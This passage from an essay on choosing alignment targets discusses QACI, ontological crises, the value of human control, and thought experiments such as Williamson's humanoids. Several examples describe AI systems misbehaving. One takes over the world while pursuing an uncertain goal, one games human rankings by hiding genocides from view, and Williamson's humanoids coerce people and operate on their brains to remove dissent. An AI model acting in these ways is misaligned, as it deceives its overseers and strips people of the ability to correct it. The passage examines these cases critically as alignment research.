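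The AI might also identify the wrong user. Some simple theories of the world imply that it is running inside a simulation. If it came to believe one of these, it might take whoever runs the simulation to be its user and serve them instead of Ruth. The proposal also assumes a single user, so it does not yet cover humanity, and Kosoy leaves the extension to groups as an exercise for the reader. She calls the approach informal. It specifies what the AI should maximise, but nobody yet knows an algorithm that could do it, even approximately.

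### Asking what someone would have answered

Tamsin Leake's *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI) also refers to a person in the past. The AI works out what that person would have answered if asked for a utility function, rather than trying to infer one from their behaviour.

When Ruth starts this AI, it generates a gigabyte of random data and sends it to her computer. She looks at the file, spends a day in her office, and sends something back, though it hardly matters what. The rest of the AI starts running only after that. Its goal is to maximise whatever utility function Ruth would have sent back if the file had contained the question "What should the utility function be?"

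The random file is so long that the same data is very unlikely to occur anywhere else by chance, so the AI can use it to find that particular day in that office. The AI then considers how the day would have gone if the file had been different.

A day is too short to work out what an AI should do with the world, so Ruth's answer can refer to another imaginary day. She can write down her progress and reply, in effect, "use whatever I would have answered if the file had contained these notes." The next Ruth has no memory of the first one's work, but she can read the notes and add to them. The chain can continue for as long as necessary, and it can branch, with fifty Ruths working on different parts of the problem and another comparing their results.

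The real day is fixed, including Ruth, her office and everything she knew that morning. The AI must compute how a long series of imaginary days would have gone. Leake and Persson set out the mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal* and believe it includes most of the critical details. The definition of the imaginary days still matters a great deal, because if the formula finds a copy of the file on a backup drive and changes that one, Ruth never sees the question.

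Long chains are also fragile. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each day that something ruins the answer, such as Ruth spilling coffee on the keyboard and sending gibberish. A chain of a million days, or about 2,700 years of work, would have a 37% chance of reaching the end intact. The AI could put each question to a thousand slightly different Ruths and ignore answers that make no sense. That would filter out the gibberish, but not a persuasive bad idea that got into the notes and convinced all of them.

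The AI also has to act before it knows its goal. Leake hopes it would be careful, because whatever Ruth chooses, she would probably object to widespread damage. Yet in Leake's story of how the plan might succeed, the AI takes over the world and turns large uninhabited areas into computers to improve its guesses. The story assumes the AI does this carefully, but if its early guesses about Ruth are poor, it could do a lot of harm before it learns what she would have objected to.

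### Decisions from many possible lives

QACI relies on one day, repeated. Nesov, in *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, proposes using all the lives a person might have lived.

Nesov begins with free will. Everything you do happens through the laws of physics, and in a deterministic world a good enough physicist could predict it. Many philosophers think you can still be the one who decides, because what happens depends on your decision. Nesov thinks a superintelligence can likewise know what you will decide, and even act for you without telling you, while you keep your influence over the action.

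A person's decisions depend on whom she meets and what happens to her, and a superintelligence could change her so much that the decisions are no longer hers. A computer program does not have this problem, because its code settles every step, and a machine that altered a step would be running a different program.

Nesov's answer is to consider every possible history of the person, under every possible influence. Outside events determine which history comes true, but the whole collection depends only on her. He then excludes histories that are not legitimate, such as those in which something rewrites her brain. The remaining histories might include some set in worlds without superintelligent AI or exceptionally skilled swindlers, and some in which her ability to think gradually improves. Her decisions across all the remaining histories would together define what she legitimately decides.

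Someone still has to decide which histories are legitimate and how to combine them. Nesov would leave most of these decisions to the person herself, as she appears in the histories. The result would be a *fixed point*, a set of histories in which her decisions about which histories to include select that same set.

There could be several such sets, though. Suppose that in some lives Ruth moves to a remote farm, and in others she joins a university. The farmers think constant argument and news distort people's judgement, while the academics think isolation does, so each group approves a set containing only its own members. Including both sets avoids choosing between them, but then someone has to decide how much weight each gets. The full collection does not depend on which life Ruth lives, but it may contain more than one answer.

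On this account, a superintelligence cannot make people's decisions for them, because a process that doesn't depend on how Ruth would decide isn't following her decisions. It also can't help her much unless she asks for help within a history, because too much help would make that history illegitimate. One reader objected that people could still lose their agency by deferring to the AI and never developing skills such as self-control. Nesov replied that he was addressing the claim that human decisions would become unnecessary. He thinks the people in the histories are enough to guide the AI, even if they never exist in any concrete form.

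This does not answer the reader's worry about living people, and it weakens the comparison with physics. When Ruth decides to raise her arm, the decision she actually made takes effect through physics. Nesov's AI would instead follow decisions she might have made in other lives, and could use them to overrule the one she makes in this life.

### What an AI could learn about the dead

Suppose a pandemic kills everyone a week after Ruth starts the AI. The three targets would remain as well defined as before, because the goals Ruth had, the answer she would have given, and the collection of her possible lives would all be unchanged.

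Recovery is harder. The AI might predict Ruth quite well if it scanned her brain in time, but if it has only her emails and a week of camera footage, many different versions of her fit the evidence. QACI's random file doesn't help, because it shows only where she was. The AI could have resolved its doubts by asking her while she was alive, but now it may never be able to.

Suppose it concludes that there is a 60% chance Ruth would want the Earth left to wildlife, and a 40% chance she would want it to raise new people from frozen embryos. It should keep the embryos frozen while it can still learn more from the records. But if the records run out, it will have to choose which of the two possible preferences to act on, or leave the embryos in the freezer until they are no longer viable.

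The records are also very uneven across humanity. Someone who posted online every day left far more evidence than a farmer who never used the internet. An AI serving everyone who was alive in 2030 would have to give the prolific writers more influence, or guess what the others wanted by looking at people who seemed similar, and those who had died couldn't correct a wrong guess.

### Can the dead be harmed or helped?

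Even if the AI works out what the dead wanted, it is unclear whether carrying out their wishes does them any good. The philosopher George Pitcher defended the possibility in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984). He distinguished the dead person as she is now, perhaps just a corpse or dust, from the living person she once was. Nothing can harm dust, but Pitcher thinks that betraying her after her death harms the living person she was.

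This seems to require the present to affect the past, but Pitcher denied that it does. He pointed out that if the world were destroyed during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, that would make it true that Reagan, even while in office, was the second-to-last president. The destruction would not change anything that happened in Reagan's White House. Similarly, if Ruth hoped that the forests would last and a machine burns them down 200 years later, the burning makes it true that Ruth, while alive, was someone whose hope would fail.

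Joel Feinberg adopted Pitcher's account in *Harm to Others* (1984). He thought that events harm people by setting back their interests, whether or not they feel anything. If someone ruins your reputation in a distant city, you may be worse off even if you never hear about it. Feinberg did not see why it should make a decisive difference if you had died before it happened.

Opponents can accept that later events make new descriptions of Ruth true but deny that these descriptions matter to her welfare. Reagan would have been no worse off in 1985 if he had been the second-to-last president. Pitcher has to explain why Ruth is worse off for being someone whose hope will fail, and his explanation is that she cared about the forests. Anyone who thinks benefit and harm require awareness will not accept this.

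Other critics have tried to explain why we honour the wishes of the dead without supposing that it benefits them. Joan Callahan argued in 1987 that when we feel bound to carry out a dead person's wishes, it is often because we think what the person wanted was worthwhile anyway. Ernest Partridge argued in 1981 that the dead have no interests, but that the living have good reason to maintain a practice of respecting dead people's wishes, since they want their own wishes respected after they die.

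Partridge's reason does not carry over easily to an empty world, where nobody is left to lose confidence in the practice. An AI built to carry out humanity's wishes might comfort people beforehand, as a will comforts someone who is dying. But the comfort comes from believing the AI will do it, so they have it whether or not the AI does. On Callahan's view, the machines should restore the forests only if the forests are worth restoring, and they could work that out without studying the dead. So after extinction, the claim that a fixed target benefits anyone depends heavily on Pitcher and Feinberg being right.

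### A veto for the past

If people survive, the main objection to a reference date is that the moral mistakes of that time may last forever. A guest interviewed by Wiblin (2026) argues that if we try to lock in today's best guesses about a good future, we risk locking in errors we can't yet see.

Yudkowsky raises this problem when discussing whether programmers should preview what their AI will do before they let it act. A preview would let them stop a disaster, but he asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. He expects that something about the distant future would horrify us too, however well things go, because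 moral progress means giving up some of our present views.

He considers appointing a *Last Judge*, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome and either let the AI proceed or stop it. Programmers who could keep using this veto would gain some control over the outcome, so he would limit them to about three attempts. Choosing one outcome out of three gives them 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3), and choosing one out of sixteen would give them 4 bits. He thinks anyone who needed sixteen attempts should rethink the whole strategy.

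The judge's horror may also be weak evidence that a future is bad if good futures would shock her as well. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the possible outcomes are good, and that she rejects 90% of the bad ones but also 60% of the good ones because they seem strange. When she rejects an outcome, the chance that it is bad rises only from 50% to 60%. When she approves one, that chance falls to 20%. Her approval would therefore be informative, but programmers who obeyed every veto would reject most of the good futures.

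Yudkowsky does not settle whether an AI needs a Last Judge. His general rule is to trust nothing until it has proved to work better than you do, and he hopes a better theory will show what checks are necessary. He objects to programmers writing a permanent bill of rights themselves, but not to every lasting restriction. He guesses that humanity's extrapolated volition might choose such a bill, which would bind people even if they later changed their minds.

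These examples count most strongly against fixing the target to what people say at the reference date, which none of the three constructions has to do. In QACI, Ruth can spend thousands of imaginary years reconsidering her views. CEV also starts from the people alive when the AI is built, but it extrapolates their moral growth. An AI built in 1800 might have worked out that many opponents of interracial marriage relied on false beliefs about race and would have dropped their objection if they had known better. But it is hard to know how many would have done so, or how much further they would have had to change before we would trust their preferences to guide an AI in 2000.

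People at the reference date may also want later generations to make their own decisions, so fixing the target to their wants need not rule out change. This reply is attractive, but it brings back the problem of induced wants. If Ruth wanted her grandchildren to decide for themselves, the AI must work out whether grandchildren who grew up with AI companions are doing so. Her views about fair and unfair influence might help if she had thought about influences like the ones they grew up with.

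The choice of date also involves a trade-off. A date in 1950 would exclude the influence of chatbots and recommendation algorithms, but it would also exclude most people now alive and more than seventy years of moral change. A date just before the launch of a superintelligence would include far more living people, but many of them would already have taken advice from earlier AI systems for years. PreDCA uses the user's preferences from just before its own AI began to affect her, so it would include any that another company's AI had given her the year before.

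### Human values without AI

A target could avoid some of this by following people as they would have developed without AI. Nesov's collection includes such histories, and the natural-shifts objective depends on a similar comparison. Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, thinks the comparison is unusable. A superintelligence would soon give people powerful ways to change what they want, such as tailored persuasion, drugs, genetic engineering and devices connected to the brain. It would also transform the society their values respond to. To work out how their values would have developed without its influence, it would have to imagine people living in the same society without the AI that made it possible. Dearnaley finds that far-fetched and doubts people would want it anyway.

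He doesn't think the AI should simply follow current wants either. He compares that to fixing a weathervane to the front of a self-driving car and programming the car to go wherever it points. The car's movement affects the vane, and the vane steers the car. People might approve of every small change in their values and still end up with values they would have rejected at the start. Keeping today's values fixed while everything else changes also seems like a bad idea to him, like a company that still makes the products that were in style fifty years ago. He is looking for something in between but does not claim to have found it.

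One reply is that people should fix only their most basic values and let everything else change as they learn. Someone who cares about suffering might start to care about fish after learning that they feel pain, without changing her basic value. Dearnaley doubts that people's values divide neatly into basic ones and the rest, and thinks many people could not say which of their own wants are basic. Opponents of interracial marriage in 1800 might have listed their opposition among their basic values.

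His objection is strongest against proposals that need a realistic forecast of society without AI. It has less force against QACI, which needs only some imaginary days in an unchanged office. Nesov can also reply that his histories are settings in which a person can think without interference, not forecasts, so an imaginary world that kept the technology of 2030 for another century might work quite well, even though it is unlikely.

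But the more an imaginary world protects people from AI, the less it prepares them for decisions about a world that AI has transformed. After fifty years in a quiet town, an imaginary Ruth might know well what she thinks about forests, work and friendship. But the AI might then have to decide whether two of her great-grandchildren may merge their minds, a question she may never have considered.

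## When old wants no longer fit the new world

Ruth may be unable to say whether her great-grandchildren should merge because the words she uses, such as "person" and "family", come from a world where minds can't merge. Even her ordinary wishes depend on what the world contains. She may want to be buried beside her husband, but if people stop dying, there will be no burials. She may hope that her son finds steady work. In 2030, a steady job gives him an income, something useful to do and a reason to get up in the morning. If nobody has a job a century later, an AI acting on her wish would have to decide which of these she cared about.

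### An agent with a new model of the world

In AI research, an *ontology* is the set of things and states that a model of the world contains. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal is defined in one ontology and that then adopts a better one. For example, the agent's goal might be to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may no longer be able to calculate the temperature. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

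Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because those stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the room, not the signal, and the agent might learn to manipulate the signal.

He proposes translating the goal. Let O₀ be the old set of states, O₁ the new set, and U the function that scores the old states. He looks for a map φ from O₁ to O₀, so that the agent can give each new state the score of the old state it corresponds to. The new scoring function is U ∘ φ. The map can be uncertain, in which case the agent averages the scores of the possible old states, weighted by probability.

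A computer finds φ by searching for two maps, one from the old model to the new and one back, that make the models' predictions match as closely as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the result back, it should get roughly the prediction that the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

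De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The computer matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and matched the new corridor's middle square about equally to the two inner squares of the old one. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

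The example becomes harder if we suppose the designers wanted the agent on the third square from the left. Under the same map, the new fourth square scores 1 and the new middle square only about 0.5, so the agent should go to the fourth. This is correct if the designers chose the third square because it was next to the right-hand end of the old corridor, but wrong if they chose it because it was two steps from the left-hand end. The method compares only how the two corridors behave, so it cannot take the designers' reasons into account.

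De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and it would require too much computation for large models.

### Trees and ghosts

A programmer can read the model of the world that de Blanc's agent uses, but an AI has to guess a person's model from what she says and does. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this makes it hard even to define what it would mean to learn her values.

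He imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but few of the pictures show it. People rank a world lower only when they notice mass graves in the news. The AI therefore learns to make a world look good by keeping genocides out of the news, even though people wanted the world to be good.

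The obvious correction is to have the AI aim at the things people value and not at their impressions of them, but it's unclear how to do this when those things don't exist. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts, for example, wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are.

Wentworth represents a person as choosing actions A to maximise E[u(X) | A], where X stands for the variables in her own model of the world. Most of these are *latent variables*, which she infers rather than observes directly, such as whether a stranger is happy or whether the brown and green shape outside is a tree. Her utility function u takes these variables as inputs, so it has a definite meaning only inside her model. An AI that uses her model will share her mistakes about the world, but a better model may not contain the things she cares about. The *pointers problem* is to work out what in the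 world, if anything, her latent variables refer to.

Wentworth thinks some of the concepts in people's wants refer to something real. Even an alien would find it useful to recognise trees, because examining one tree tells you something about others. An AI with a very different model of the world could therefore probably find the trees a person wants it to protect.

The AI could also describe its possible actions and let people rank those. People would then have to predict the effects, and some actions might not fit their model of the world at all. For example, a medieval farmer asked to approve a genetic engineering programme would have no concept of genes.

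### A wish about three children

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, doubts that people know how to get through an ontological crisis, even though they have learned a great deal of physics without losing their values. He compares them to a robot that collects spare change around the house. Its goal is defined in terms of coins and furniture, so its program crashes when a prankster upgrades its model of the world to particle physics. He suggests that people avoid crashing because they never fully upgrade. They still divide the world into themselves, other people and "dumb matter", and use physics only when they need it. They have never had to say which movements of particles count as pain or make up one person.

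LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives losing faith in God as an example of such a crisis in humans. Dai considers it a mild one at most, because a world without gods still consists of people and matter. He expects much more trouble if people can have huge numbers of copies or merge into group minds with no clear boundaries.

Suppose that in 2030 Ruth tells her AI, "I want my children to have good lives." Her children are Daniel, Mira and Sam. Sixty years later, Ruth is dead and her children have changed.

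Daniel has made nine copies of his mind, which run on computers. The original Daniel still lives in his old body, is lonely, and rates his life at 2 out of 10. Each copy rates its life at 7. Mira has merged with Jo, whom Ruth never met. The resulting mind remembers both childhoods, has neither woman's body, and rates its life at 5. Sam had a clinic remove his capacity for boredom and ambition, and now he happily watches the rain all day.

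The AI has the resources for only one of three projects. It can raise the original Daniel from 2 to 8, each of the nine copies from 7 to 8, or the merged mind from 5 to 9. The table shows how much each project achieves under five translations of "my children". We assume that the ratings are comparable and that, except in the first row, the merged mind counts fully as Mira.

| Translation of "my children" | Help original Daniel | Help the nine copies | Help the merged mind |
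|---|---|---|---|
| The bodies Ruth gave birth to | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone who continues a child's memories, each counting fully | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Each child once, by the average of his or her successors | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Each child once, by the worst-off successor | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Each child once, by the best-off successor | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Each project comes first under at least one translation. The AI also has to decide to what extent the merged mind is still Mira. If it counts as half Mira, the merged mind's gain falls to 2, but the winners in the table stay the same. If the AI decides that Mira no longer exists, Daniel's copies come first under the average and tie with Daniel in the last row.

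Sam's case depends on what "good lives" means. He now rates his life of watching rain at 9. Before the clinic changed him, he wanted to be a violinist and would have rated such a life at 2. Ruth, thinking in 2030 of friends, work and health, might have rated it at 4. Restoring his ambition could therefore make his life better by his old standard and by Ruth's, but worse by his current one.

The original wish doesn't settle these questions, because in 2030 every translation referred to the same three people. Each child had one body, one set of memories and one character. Everything Ruth did for them, from paying for violin lessons to sitting up with them when they were ill, fits all five rows equally well.

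More information about Ruth could rule out some translations. If she always worried most about whichever child was unhappiest, she might have hated to see the AI neglect a lonely Daniel because his copies were doing well. But she could have many such attitudes without having any view about how to count ten Daniels. Her wish would then leave the count undefined, and even a perfect scan of her brain wouldn't solve that. If she were alive, she could choose a translation, but she would be adding to her old wish rather than reporting what it had meant.

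De Blanc's method would still produce an answer, but it would have to match a world with ten Daniels to old states that contained only one. It might match that world 90% to "Daniel is happy" and 10% to "Daniel is lonely". This amounts to taking an average, which nobody would have chosen on moral grounds.

The copies might not see themselves as nine people either. Kulveit (2025) argues in *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology* that AI systems don't need a sense of self tied to one running instance, but may acquire one because people model them on humans. Daniel's copies started out human, so they may well keep the human idea of a self. But if they gave it up, an AI that insisted on treating each as a separate child would be favoring Ruth's idea of what they are over their own.

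### What ants could ask of humans

People can't give examples of options they can't imagine, so Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* puts humans in the AI's position and ants in ours. He writes short fictional memoirs by humans whose purpose is to serve ants. These humans must do what the ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts, rather than what a kind human would think best for ants.

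In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. Nobody asked them to study disease, so when the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans keep building. The second group has more freedom and gets satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. These humans breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside the ants and spear them, usually in time to protect the ants. The ants can't object to the farms because they can't understand what a farm is.

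Conitzer then tries tighter restrictions. Some humans may study whatever they like but must act as before, so they identify a deadly fungus but don't treat it. Others may only give the ants information, which works for telling them where food is but not for explaining infection. A third group may act on its knowledge, but only in ways the ants would recognise. These humans can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

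In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except alter what is sacred to the ants, above all the Ant Hill. They fill Mars with laboratories and plan to move the Earth to safety as the sun changes. But they are never allowed to take the ants to another planet, even if the ants might have liked to go. An AI that protected Ruth's idea of a family in this way might have stopped Daniel from copying himself.

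The last group tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After much controversy, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants would want to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that such questions have answers, since an ant that understood relativity would be very different from real ants. The Council might instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would mostly follow its own view of what is good for them.

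This is a problem for extrapolated volition as well as for simpler targets. One reply is that people, unlike ants, have language and can keep learning, perhaps with help from AI. Conitzer finds this fairly plausible, but sees no reason to be confident that humans can understand everything important. People still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of studying it. He suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving all the problems of philosophy. He does not conclude that alignment is hopeless, since computer scientists often find adequate solutions to problems they cannot solve perfectly.

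Conitzer assumes that people's brains stay roughly as they are. The ants in his example lack the concepts to understand what their servants can do, whereas Ruth's concepts no longer work because her children have changed. An AI could face both problems at once.

### The pill in the Netherlands

Technology has changed people's moral concepts before. *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (Swierstra, 2013) uses the contraceptive pill as an example. Before the pill, Dutch sexual morality allowed sex only within marriage and only to have children. Women had less freedom than men, and people considered marital rape logically and legally impossible. In the decades after the pill arrived, sex before marriage became acceptable, couples planned their children, and marital rape became a crime.

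Fear of pregnancy had helped to enforce the old rules, and the pill let women break them with less risk. Swierstra does not claim that the pill determined the outcome. Where husbands held power, the pill could even weaken a wife's position, because she could no longer refuse sex by pointing to the risk of pregnancy.

Suppose a Dutch father in 1955 wanted his daughter to be respectable. By 1985 she lives with a man she has not married, and all her neighbours respect her. The father has what he wanted if "respectable" means having the good opinion of decent people, but not if it means chaste, a distinction he would hardly have made in 1955.

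An AI that judged the change by the standards of 1955 might have kept the pill from women. One that used the standards of 1985 would have approved, but, like the final-reward objective, it might approve of almost any change that also altered people's standards. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) distinguishes changes in what people believe is right from changes in what is right. It covers only changes in belief, so it explains how technology alters moral views but not which views are better.

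Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, takes up that second question. A society's values could change for the better, for the worse or in a morally neutral way, or people could be too uncertain to judge. Philosophers who base values on desires can easily explain how values change, but find it harder to say that one set is better than another. Those who think values exist independently of us have a fixed standard, but must explain how anyone knows what it is.

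Van de Poel suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good, which people can justifiably change when they acquire new information or experience. This gives a reason to prefer the later Dutch view of marital rape if people reached it partly by learning what wives had suffered. The approach is less helpful when an AI controls much of what people learn and experience, because their new beliefs may be justified by what they have seen even if they have seen only what the AI showed them.

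Swierstra thinks people should aim for "moral resilience", an attitude that is both robust and flexible, rather than try to protect fixed norms from technology. This seems sensible for people who can argue about each change as it arrives. But it is hard to turn into an instruction for an AI, because the instruction would have to specify which values may change and by how much.

### How far people can stretch their concepts

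The problem may be less serious than this suggests. One of Dai's readers remarked that he still had no trouble eating apples after learning that they are made of atoms. People also extend their concepts to new cases without a formal method, and often do it well.

The mechanical ventilator, for example, let doctors keep a body going after the brain had stopped functioning, so "alive" no longer had one clear meaning. It also preserved organs for transplant, so people had to ask whether it was acceptable to keep a body going for that purpose. Danaher and Sætra describe how most ethicists came to accept this, preferably with prior consent, and how a new concept, brain death, emerged. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) adds that new concepts like this one help determine a technology's moral effects.

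An AI might learn to extend concepts as people do. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx calls predicting the rest of someone's values from a limited sample the *value generalization problem*. In easy cases, new wants follow from old ones. Someone who hates getting wet will want an umbrella, even if she has never seen one.

But people had time to argue about brain death, and most deaths were as easy to recognise as before. The new concept settled a limited set of cases in an otherwise familiar world. If most people had copies, there would be few ordinary cases left to reason from. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, criticises discussions of the subject for usually picking examples with a fairly obvious resolution, and offers one that its author would not know how to resolve.

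Extending a concept can also require a choice that the old concept does not settle, and after extinction nobody would be left to make it. Someone who asked his doctors in 1940 to keep him alive as long as possible had not decided whether "alive" meant having a beating heart or a working brain. Different societies might have chosen differently, and their later concepts would have built on that choice, much as Nadia's values depended on which book she read first.

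If people survive, the AI can ask them. But another of Dai's readers wondered how to weigh everyone's views equally once people can upload their minds to computers. Before Ruth's family can vote on what "my children" should mean, someone has to decide whether the ten Daniels get ten votes or one.

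## Whether satisfied preferences are enough without control

An AI that could predict how Ruth's family would vote might conclude that the vote is unnecessary. Suppose an AI runs a whole town this way, by predicting what residents would choose. It keeps the library open because they want it open, sends the buses where they would have sent them, and settles planning disputes much as the elected council would have. The council still meets, but it has nothing to decide. Greta, a lifelong resident, gets nearly everything she wants from the town but has no influence over how it is run.

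Philosophers would disagree about whether she lacks anything. On what we can call the *satisfaction view*, only satisfied preferences count, so her lack of control matters only if she minds it. On the *protection view*, control matters because it protects her from the AI's mistakes and neglect. On the *agency view*, making decisions and acting on them are part of a good life. On the *self-rule view*, people are entitled to govern themselves whether or not this makes their lives better.

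### Satisfaction and the experience machine

The satisfaction view fits much of ordinary life. Most people leave their water supply to engineers without feeling diminished. Yudkowsky says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he would not care whether he or an AI found the cure. The view can also protect people's control over their lives, because an AI should give weight to a wish to run one's own affairs, as it would to any other preference. But the view doesn't require anyone to tell a contented person that her life is missing something.

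The best-known challenge is Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagines a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, come out briefly to choose the next two, and don't know while inside that none of it is real. Nozick thinks most of us would refuse to plug in for life, for three reasons. We want to do things, not just feel as if we had done them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for decades is neither brave nor cowardly. We also want contact with a reality that people did not make.

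This is a good argument against the theory that only experiences matter, but it doesn't refute the satisfaction view. Someone in the tank who wanted to write a novel has not written one, so her preference is unsatisfied. Greta's preference is satisfied, because her library really is open.

Her situation is closer to another of Nozick's thought experiments, the *result machine*, which produces in the world any result you would have produced yourself. He found such machines disturbing because they live our lives for us, and suggested that we want to "live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality". Kraut (2024) similarly describes living our lives as something no machine can do for us. A defender of the satisfaction view can agree that most people want this, so the disagreement is about someone who doesn't.

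Nozick wrote in 1989 that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. If he is right and the same is true of control, an AI cannot make up for people's loss of control by getting them to stop wanting it. But if control matters only because people want it, an AI could make up for the loss this way.

Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, argues that the thought experiment cannot decide between theories of well-being. It relies on what people would choose, and on her account only someone who already believes that well-being consists in getting what one prefers should accept that test. One reply is that people's choices might be evidence of what is good for them even if they aren't what makes it good, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature.

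The readings may be unreliable, though. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* lists several biases that critics have suspected, including doubts about whether the machine would work and reluctance to abandon one's family. Another is *status quo bias*, a preference for one's current situation. De Brigard (2010) tested for it in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* by telling students that they were already in the machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. He told one group that in real life they were in a maximum-security prison, another that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and a third nothing about their real lives. About half of each of the last two groups chose to stay. Each group had only 24 students, but de Brigard concludes that reluctance to plug in is not evidence that people value being in touch with reality.

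Dan Weijers later tested a version that removed the status quo and other distractions and asked people to choose for a stranger. Opposition to the machine was about 40 percentage points lower than for Nozick's original. These surveys are about illusion, so they bear only indirectly on Greta. But they give a reason to distrust the horror many people feel on first hearing about her town, since those people would be comparing it with a life in which they are used to having some say.

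### Control as protection

John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that people's interests are secure only when they are able and disposed to stand up for them. Even well-meaning rulers overlook the interests of people who cannot complain. This supports the protection view and is also the main worry behind gradual disempowerment.

An example with invented numbers shows how much correction can matter. Suppose Greta's town makes 1,000 decisions a year. The AI gets 1% of them wrong by the residents' own standards, but it can't recognise these mistakes and nobody else can reverse them. The old council got 10% wrong, but people complained and it reversed each mistake within about a year. Under the council, roughly 100 bad decisions were in force at any time. Under the AI, ten more accumulate each year, so there are 100 after ten years and 200 after twenty.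 The town eventually ends up worse off with the AI, even though the AI makes fewer mistakes each year.

Now suppose the AI finds and reverses a fifth of its outstanding mistakes every year. The number outstanding then levels off at around 50, half as many as under the council, and anyone who values control only as protection should let the AI keep running the town. Mill's argument assumes that nobody else will look after people's interests as reliably as they do themselves. That may have been true of every ruler so far, but a sufficiently capable and well-meaning AI could make it false.

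Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947) describes a well-intentioned AI that people cannot correct. Underhill sells clumsy household robots in a small town. A new firm opens nearby, run by sleek black humanoids whose motto is "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm". They ask him to sign over his property in exchange for their service. When he says he would rather run his own business and support his own family, a humanoid tells him that this is no longer possible. The humanoids take over policing, say driving is too dangerous for people, and send a unit to his house that opens the kitchen door for him, the same door whose screen he had happily mended the evening before.

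Sledge, who built the humanoids after a war destroyed his planet, tries to destroy the central brain that controls them and fails. As Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* explains, the humanoids operate on the brains of people who find their protection frustrating, to remove the impulse to rebel. Sledge comes back from surgery happy, with no memory of his past. Underhill goes home and sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

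Each view can explain why this outcome is bad. Underhill wanted to keep his business, so the humanoids frustrated his preferences. They also pursued safety too far, and nobody could correct them. He lost the small jobs he enjoyed, and he never agreed to any of it. The story as a whole is a poor test of whether control matters on its own, because the humanoids do so much else wrong. Sledge's case after his operation is a better test. He now has what he wants, so someone who holds the satisfaction view can object only by appealing to what Sledge wanted before.

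### Help that makes effort pointless

Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) describes a case without the coercion or surgery. A powerful AI predicts that you will earn $999,750 if it leaves you alone. Its goal is for you to have at least $1 million, so it gives you $250 and leaves, and you earn the rest.

In one sense, you made 99.975% of the money yourself. But in another, your hard work made no difference, because if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen it and given you the full million. An AI that gave you a flat $1 million and left you to earn what you liked on top would have helped you far more while interfering less. The table compares the two policies, assuming the AI always predicts correctly.

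| What you earn | Total if the AI tops you up to $1 million | Total if the AI gives you a flat $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

Under the top-up policy, nothing a person earns below $1 million affects what they end up with. As Nesov argued, an AI does not take people's decisions away just by predicting them. People lose control when the AI uses its prediction to cancel the effect of whatever they decide.

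Yudkowsky imagines a sceptic who objects that this makes the value of the AI's help depend on how the AI reasoned. If the AI gave you the flat million because it wanted you to end up with exactly $1,999,750, you would have the same money, but your efforts would again be pointless. One of his readers suggested looking instead at what the AI would have done if you had done more or less work. An AI aiming at an exact total would have changed its gift to compensate, while one giving a flat amount would not. This test seems clearer and doesn't require examining the AI's thoughts.

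Relying on help can also weaken people. Yudkowsky compares them to children with a hundred-million-dollar trust fund, some of whom never find a reason to exert themselves. He rejects an AI that secretly helps while pretending it won't, because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe they do.

He suggests a world with better rules and no further interference. Gravity makes no exceptions, so people can learn how it works and build aeroplanes. Similarly, he argues, judges follow precedent partly so that people can predict the consequences of what they do. In Greta's town, the AI might fix a formula for the budget and leave residents to decide how to use their share.

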